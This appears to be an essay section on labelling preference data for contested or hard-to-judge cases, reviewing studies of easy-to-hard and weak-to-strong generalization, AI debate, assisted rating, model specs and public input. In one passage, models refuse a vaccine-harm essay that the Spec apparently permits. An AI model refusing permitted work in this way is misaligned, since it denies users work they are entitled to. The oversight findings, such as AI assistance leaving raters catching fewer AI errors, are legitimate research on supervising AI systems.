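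Where people's values differ, the developer needs many people on each question. With 10,000 labels, 20 people could judge each of 400 pairs with a wide value gap, and five of the 20 could judge each pair again later. Twenty votes measure an even split with a standard error of 11 percentage points, compared with 22 for five votes. Every label should also carry a strength rating and an anonymous identifier for the annotator. It has been proved that anonymous votes alone are not enough, while the case for more than ten people per question rests on simulations of evaluation. We can only infer that a model trained on these labels would represent the different camps better than one trained on 10,000 separate pairs.

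## Who should judge the hard cases, and how?

Some comparisons are hard because the judge can't tell which response is right, and others because well-informed people want different things. An annotator may be unable to find the fault in a long program, for example, but the program either works or it doesn't. Expert help or more time could settle that comparison, but might only clarify each side's reasons on the pet-discipline question.

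Many prompts raise both factual and moral questions, such as whether hitting a dog makes it more likely to bite and whether hitting it is acceptable. It helps to ask whether evidence would lead the two camps to agree. If it would, the developer needs a better judge; otherwise, the developer needs a fair way to decide what the model should do.

### Training on cases that people can judge

When the right answer is hard to see, a developer can label only easier cases and hope that the training carries over. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this mainly with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They gave it either easy or hard questions with answers, then tested it on hard questions only. The questions covered science, mathematics and general knowledge, and the researchers ranked them by seven measures of difficulty,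 such as school grade and number of reasoning steps. Their main result was a ratio:

Supervision gap recovered = (accuracy after easy examples − accuracy with none) / (accuracy after hard examples − accuracy with none)

If a model scored 50% without examples, 60% after hard ones and 58% after easy ones, the easy examples would have produced 80% of the improvement that the hard ones did. In the experiments, this share was usually between 70% and 100%. The share fell as the examples got much easier than the test. On college science questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples.

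When Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, spending the budget on easy labels more often than not gave higher accuracy on hard questions than spending it on hard ones. Easy labels also did better on the college questions when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

Ten third-grade questions can't teach a model college physics. The researchers think the examples draw out knowledge the model already has from pretraining, which would explain why the examples' difficulty matters so little. The result is therefore weaker evidence about tasks where the model lacks the knowledge. It also comes from questions with known answers, because nobody could have scored the test otherwise.

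Checking a solution is often easier than writing one, so a model trained to check solutions might generalize better to harder problems than one trained to write them. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* using MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. They trained a reward model to judge each step of a solution, using only problems from levels 1 to 3, and then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows accuracy on 500 test problems.

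| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on levels 1–3 | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| SFT on all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| SFT on levels 1–3, then DPO on levels 1–3 | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| SFT on levels 1–3, then DPO on all levels | 49.6% | 10.7% | 29.2% |
| SFT on levels 1–3, then PPO on all levels | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

The best overall score, 34.0%, beat the 33.0% of an earlier model that had trained on answers at every level. But most of the improvement was on easy problems. The percentages correspond to 23 more correct answers on easy problems than before this training, and 3 more on the 262 hard ones (42, up from 39). DPO also reached the top score without training on any hard problems. Adding them, with the reward model as the only judge, made the model worse at hard problems.

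The reward model was more useful for choosing among finished answers. A 34-billion-parameter model wrote up to 1,024 solutions to each problem, and Sun and colleagues weighted each solution's vote by its score from the reward model. Accuracy reached 52.5%, whereas a simple majority vote over 256 solutions gave at most 46.0%. The advantage over simple voting was larger on harder problems. This is decent evidence that a judge trained on easy cases can recognise some good answers to harder ones, but the DPO result gives reason not to train on all of its judgements.

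Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, argue that such studies overestimated how far training carries over. They measured difficulty by what models get wrong, using a formula from educational testing:

P(model answers correctly) = σ(model's ability − question's difficulty)

It has the same form as Bradley–Terry, with a model and a question in place of two responses. Kordi and colleagues fitted it to the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks and divided each benchmark into ten bands of difficulty. They then used SFT to train seven models on one band at a time and tested them on the other nine bands. Training helped mostly on neighbouring bands, and accuracy on distant bands sometimes fell below its level before training.

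The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because human measures of difficulty were almost unrelated to difficulty for models. A set of college questions contains many that a model finds easy, so Hase and colleagues' hard test may have been easier for the model than its label suggests. The newer result should not be taken as final either, because a band of GSM8K held only about 130 questions. The models trained on them five times after learning to follow instructions, so some of the damage may have come from the SFT itself. The hardest bands may also contain many questions with a wrong answer key, and almost every model would be marked wrong on those.

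The training method seems to matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on simpler planning problems and tested them on more complex ones. Every method except plain SFT improved results on the complex problems, and GRPO helped most. But when the same procedure appeared in a different representation, the benefit was close to zero or negative. Labels on short programs may therefore help a model with longer programs of the same kind, but there is much less reason to expect a benefit on a different kind of work.

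### Learning from a weaker judge

A developer could instead label the hard cases and accept that many labels will be wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small model in place of the human judge. They trained a much larger model, the student, on the small model's labels, and trained a copy of it on correct labels. They then measured how much of the performance gap between the small model and the copy the student closed. If the small model scored 60%, the copy 80% and the student 70%, the student would have closed half the gap.

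GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 language benchmarks when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. It did better than the weaker model because it could already do much of the task and didn't easily learn to copy some of the weaker model's mistakes. Adding a loss term that rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels, raised the share recovered to nearly 80%.

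Students did much worse on preferences. When predicting the human choices that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, they usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. With a very weak teacher, the student's accuracy rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, as the student began to copy the teacher's errors. Working up through models of intermediate size helped with chess puzzles but not with preferences.

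Burns and colleagues also point out that their set-up may be too easy. GPT-4's pretraining data included many examples of people doing these tasks well, but a future model working beyond human ability would have no such examples. That model might also imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's errors.

*Trust Functions* (2026) treats this as a data selection problem, in which the student learns when to trust the teacher's label. It calls the result "near-lossless" in its subtitle, though its review of earlier work describes a persistent gap between students with weak teachers and models trained on correct labels. It also warns that confidently wrong labels can do great damage when new cases differ from familiar ones, as hard cases often do.

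None of this resolves a contested pair. The confidence term works because the student's own prediction about a fact is often more accurate than the label. On the pet question, the student's prediction is whatever stance it learned in earlier training, and the confidence term would strengthen that stance.

### Helping people judge

AI can also help the human judge directly through debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tried this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* on 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. People argue about these claims, but experts had checked each one against the scientific literature, so the right answers were known.

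The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated for three rounds. In others, a single copy argued for a side assigned at random, so it defended the wrong side about half the time. The table shows how often judges were right before and after the sessions.

| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Single adviser: before | Single adviser: after |
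|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Mainstream judges and sceptics both improved by about 7 points after a debate. The difference between the two formats was clear for mainstream judges, but the 4.7-point difference for sceptics was not statistically significant.

With a single adviser, judges' accuracy depended heavily on whether the adviser argued for the truth. According to the detailed results, judges ended up right in 84% of sessions when it did and in 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If people reacted the same way to a more honest adviser, they would judge more accurately than they did after a debate, as long as the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time. Debate is therefore most useful when the adviser may be wrong or dishonest and the judge can't tell.

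Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and what turned out to be true. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Judges did slightly better than that after debates, scoring 0.231, but worse after a single adviser, scoring 0.335.

A newer experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), found a larger improvement in people, whose accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who heard a single expert, but the debate group started 10 points lower and had more room to improve. On related subtopics, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that difference was far from statistically significant, so it only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that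 the benefit transfers.

Weaker AI judges in that study did not correct themselves in this way. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion about weak AI judges, but their task was different. The judge saw a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument about that answer, and its verdict served as a training reward. Responding to a specific criticism may be easier than revising a belief. The same paper reviews an earlier comparison of four games between an overseer and a stronger system. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in skill, but every game became harder to oversee as the stronger system improved.

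Ordinary assistance can make raters less likely to correct the AI's errors. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied raters who checked facts with the help of an AI that could search the web. It cites a review showing that people find it harder to add anything when the AI alone is already better than they are. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, with 416 raters and 35,613 judgments on eight datasets. With the kinds of assistance they tried, raters corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose.

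An invented example shows how AI assistance can raise people's overall accuracy while reducing the number of AI errors they catch. Suppose an AI judges 80 of 100 cases correctly. People working alone get 70 right, including 10 of the 20 that the AI gets wrong. When they see the AI's verdicts, they accept nearly all of them, but fix 4 of its errors and change 2 of its correct answers to wrong ones. Their accuracy rises from 70% to 82%, but they now catch 4 of the AI's errors instead of 10, which is a worse result for a developer who employs them to catch those errors.

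Combining separate human and AI verdicts avoids this influence, but in Shi and colleagues' tests it added little on average over the better of the two. Before relying on assisted labels, a developer should therefore plant cases with known answers on which the assistant is wrong and count how many of its errors the raters catch, because overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

### Writing the answer down

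When informed people still differ, a developer can replace the vote with a document that describes how the model should behave. An annotator or another model then labels each pair by choosing the response that follows the document better. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives both principles and the reasons for them.

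Reasons are useful because no list of rules can cover every case. A bare rule against advice on hurting animals doesn't settle whether a model may explain how a shock collar works. If the rule comes with reasons, for instance that animals suffer and owners often overestimate what punishment achieves, readers can use them to judge such cases. Critics can also dispute those reasons, which they can't do with a majority label because it doesn't include any. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes a similar case for the Spec as a public reference point that people can criticise and help to improve.

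One objection is that general principles conflict, and whoever applies them then decides by their own values. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), a different team from the Zhangs cited earlier, measured how often this happens. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had models write requests for which no answer could fully satisfy both values. For example, a request for a thrilling story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson, sets creativity against moral instruction. They also wrote versions in which the user already leans towards one value. After removing failed attempts, they had more than 410,000 scenarios and analysed a varied subset of about 300,000.

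Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Claude 4 Opus, one of the twelve, wrote a scale for each of the two values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), which the researchers used to score every answer. They defined disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever value gave the larger result. If six models scored 5 and six scored 2, the disagreement would be 1.5, the threshold for "high". More than 220,000 scenarios showed significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 showed it across most of them.

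To find out whether disagreement points to faults in the rules, they took five OpenAI models and asked three judge models whether each answer complied with the Model Spec. An answer failed if most judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. They checked 1,000 scenarios of each kind:

| Scenarios | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
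| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most because when five models give different answers and all of them fail, the rules may leave no way to comply. In one such case, a user wanted information that could be dangerous but also had legitimate research uses. Helping broke the safety rules, and refusing broke the rule to assume good intentions. Within the OpenAI group, the share of scenarios where all five failed rose from 0.7% at low disagreement to 9.7% at high disagreement.

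That is a 13-fold increase from a very low base, and about nine in ten of the most divisive scenarios still had at least one acceptable answer. The method mainly saves reading time. To find 100 scenarios in which all five models fail, someone would have to read about 9,000 random ones but only about 1,000 from the most divisive group.

The judges had trouble with the rules too. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and overall agreement was moderate (0.42 on a version of kappa for several judges). In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the answer because everything in it was true, and another rejected it because leaving out established science was inaccurate. The Spec requires accuracy but doesn't specify whether an omission counts as inaccurate. An editor can use such disagreements to find the sentences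 that need rewriting, but they also make the failure rates above less certain.

Looking for disagreement among models can also miss problems. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although Zhang and colleagues read the Spec as requiring the model to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Their agreement showed only that the models had learned the same habit, much as Young's separately trained copies could agree even when they all lacked the relevant knowledge. Disagreement among models that share a rulebook is better evidence of a fault in it than disagreement among models from different companies, which may simply reflect that the companies want different things.

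The only way a developer can answer the objection about conflicting principles is to keep revising them. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a growing set of test cases, including some that the Spec doesn't yet fully address. Zhang and colleagues also point to work that applies methods of legal interpretation to conflicts between principles. Courts have long applied general rules to cases that nobody foresaw, and they publish their reasons so that later judges can follow or challenge them.

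### Asking the public

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each judged 5 to 20 prompts where the right behaviour was open to dispute, ranking four answers per prompt. OpenAI wrote three of the four answers to represent different realistic opinions, so the answers differed more in their values than those in most preference datasets. Participants explained their rankings and wrote their own criteria for a good answer.

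A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. It agreed with participants about 80% of the time on average. The largest differences concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI tried two ways of turning these differences into new rules. In one, a model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the public's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked them against what participants had written. The researcher noticed subtler points, such as how people wanted the model to handle indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher can't read the views of millions of people. OpenAI adopted some of the changes, postponed others and rejected the rest.

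We can learn little about contested questions from an average of 80%. That average would result if everyone agreed with the Spec on 60% of prompts and people split evenly on the other 40%. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. The exercise was worthwhile, but it therefore improved the rules mainly where the public already agreed, and the contested questions are harder to settle.

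Critics can also object that OpenAI chose the prompts and kept the final say. OpenAI replies that participants judged single answers and couldn't weigh effects that appear only at scale, such as political persuasion aimed at millions of users. That is a good reason not to adopt every majority view, but it would be more convincing if someone outside the company could check when it applies. OpenAI has at least released the data, so other researchers can see where its decisions departed from participants' rankings.

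### Keeping track of who preferred what

A dataset that links each vote to an annotator, even by an anonymous number, lets developers choose how to handle disagreement, which a single combined label does not. On a disputed question such as pet discipline, one developer could follow the majority, another could protect a minority with strong feelings, and a third could have the model describe both positions.

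A developer needs a record of people's views to see that a conflict exists, but the record doesn't determine whose view should prevail. It can also encourage the developer to treat people as mere examples of their group. Recording views doesn't require demographic labels, since votes on other pairs can show which annotators tend to agree. A developer who does collect political or religious details must protect them, which is a reason to collect as few as possible.

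Simulating annotators would be cheaper, but the evidence for it is mixed. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges the demographics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. After debates, the simulated judges reached the same verdict as the person they imitated 66.1% of the time, while an AI judge with no persona matched people 67.9% of the time. With a single adviser, personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. With personas, the AI judges were also more accurate than the people, at 78.5% against 70.1%. That accuracy helps with checking facts, but a simulation that departs from people's real answers is a poor way to find out what they want. The judges assessed factual claims, and agreement on values could be higher or lower.

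### Presenting several views

An answer can also explain the main positions instead of picking a side. On the pet question, it could summarize the research on punishment and explain why some owners accept mild physical correction and others reject it. People in both camps might prefer this to an answer that sides against them. This approach also avoids applying one camp's view to millions of conversations.

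However, the same format can make a false claim look respectable when the question is factual. Even in Rahman and colleagues' debates, where one side always argued for the truth, judges with mainstream views went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of sessions. An answer that involves both kinds of hard case should state established facts plainly and present several views only on the values. The model then has to distinguish the facts from the values, and the home-school example shows how easily even careful judges can disagree about that.

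Some requests also require an action. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a grieving user asks for a letter written as if by their dead father. Three Claude models declined and offered sympathy, while most other models wrote it. A survey of opinions about grief would not help here. The model can ask what the user wants or follow a default that the user can change, but someone still has to choose that default. Neutral wording doesn't remove the choice either. When a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one OpenAI model stressed fairness and another stressed the market, and the judges found that both broke the rule to stay objective.

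OpenAI suggests that future work could define several defaults for people with different values. Users could then get answers closer to their own views, but they might hear only those views. A developer could limit that risk by keeping facts and safety rules the same in every version. People would still disagree about which rules to fix, but there would be fewer disputes than if every user shared one default.

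### What disappears when contested pairs are removed

A developer who filters out contested pairs takes no side, but the model will still have a stance on the questions those pairs covered. Users will still ask about disciplining pets, for example, and the model's answers will reflect its SFT examples and pretraining, or what it learned from other pairs, such as a general tendency to refuse. That stance wasn't chosen for this question and may never have been examined.

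Putting contested pairs back into training would not necessarily help. DPO on evenly split pairs leaves a model's stance roughly where it was, and training on a 60–40 split can push it almost entirely to the majority's side. A developer may therefore have good reasons to leave contested pairs out of training, but deleting them is a mistake.

Once the contested pairs are removed, test results become misleading too. Suppose a reward model predicts 80% of labels correctly on ordinary pairs and 50% on contested ones, which make up 15% of the data. Its accuracy is 75.5% on the full test set and 80% after filtering, although the model hasn't changed. The developer also loses the best list of questions to put to the public, as well as the people whose reasons could improve the written rules. Comparing models can't fully replace that list, because models that share a default answer will agree on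 a question that divides their users.

A better procedure would move contested pairs to a separate set. For each group of similar pairs, the developer would first check whether a factual error explains the disagreement and, if so, correct the label. For the rest, someone would decide what the model should do, write down the reason, and train on examples of that behaviour. The developer would then ask the trained model the same questions and publish its answers, so that people who disagree with the default at least know what it is.
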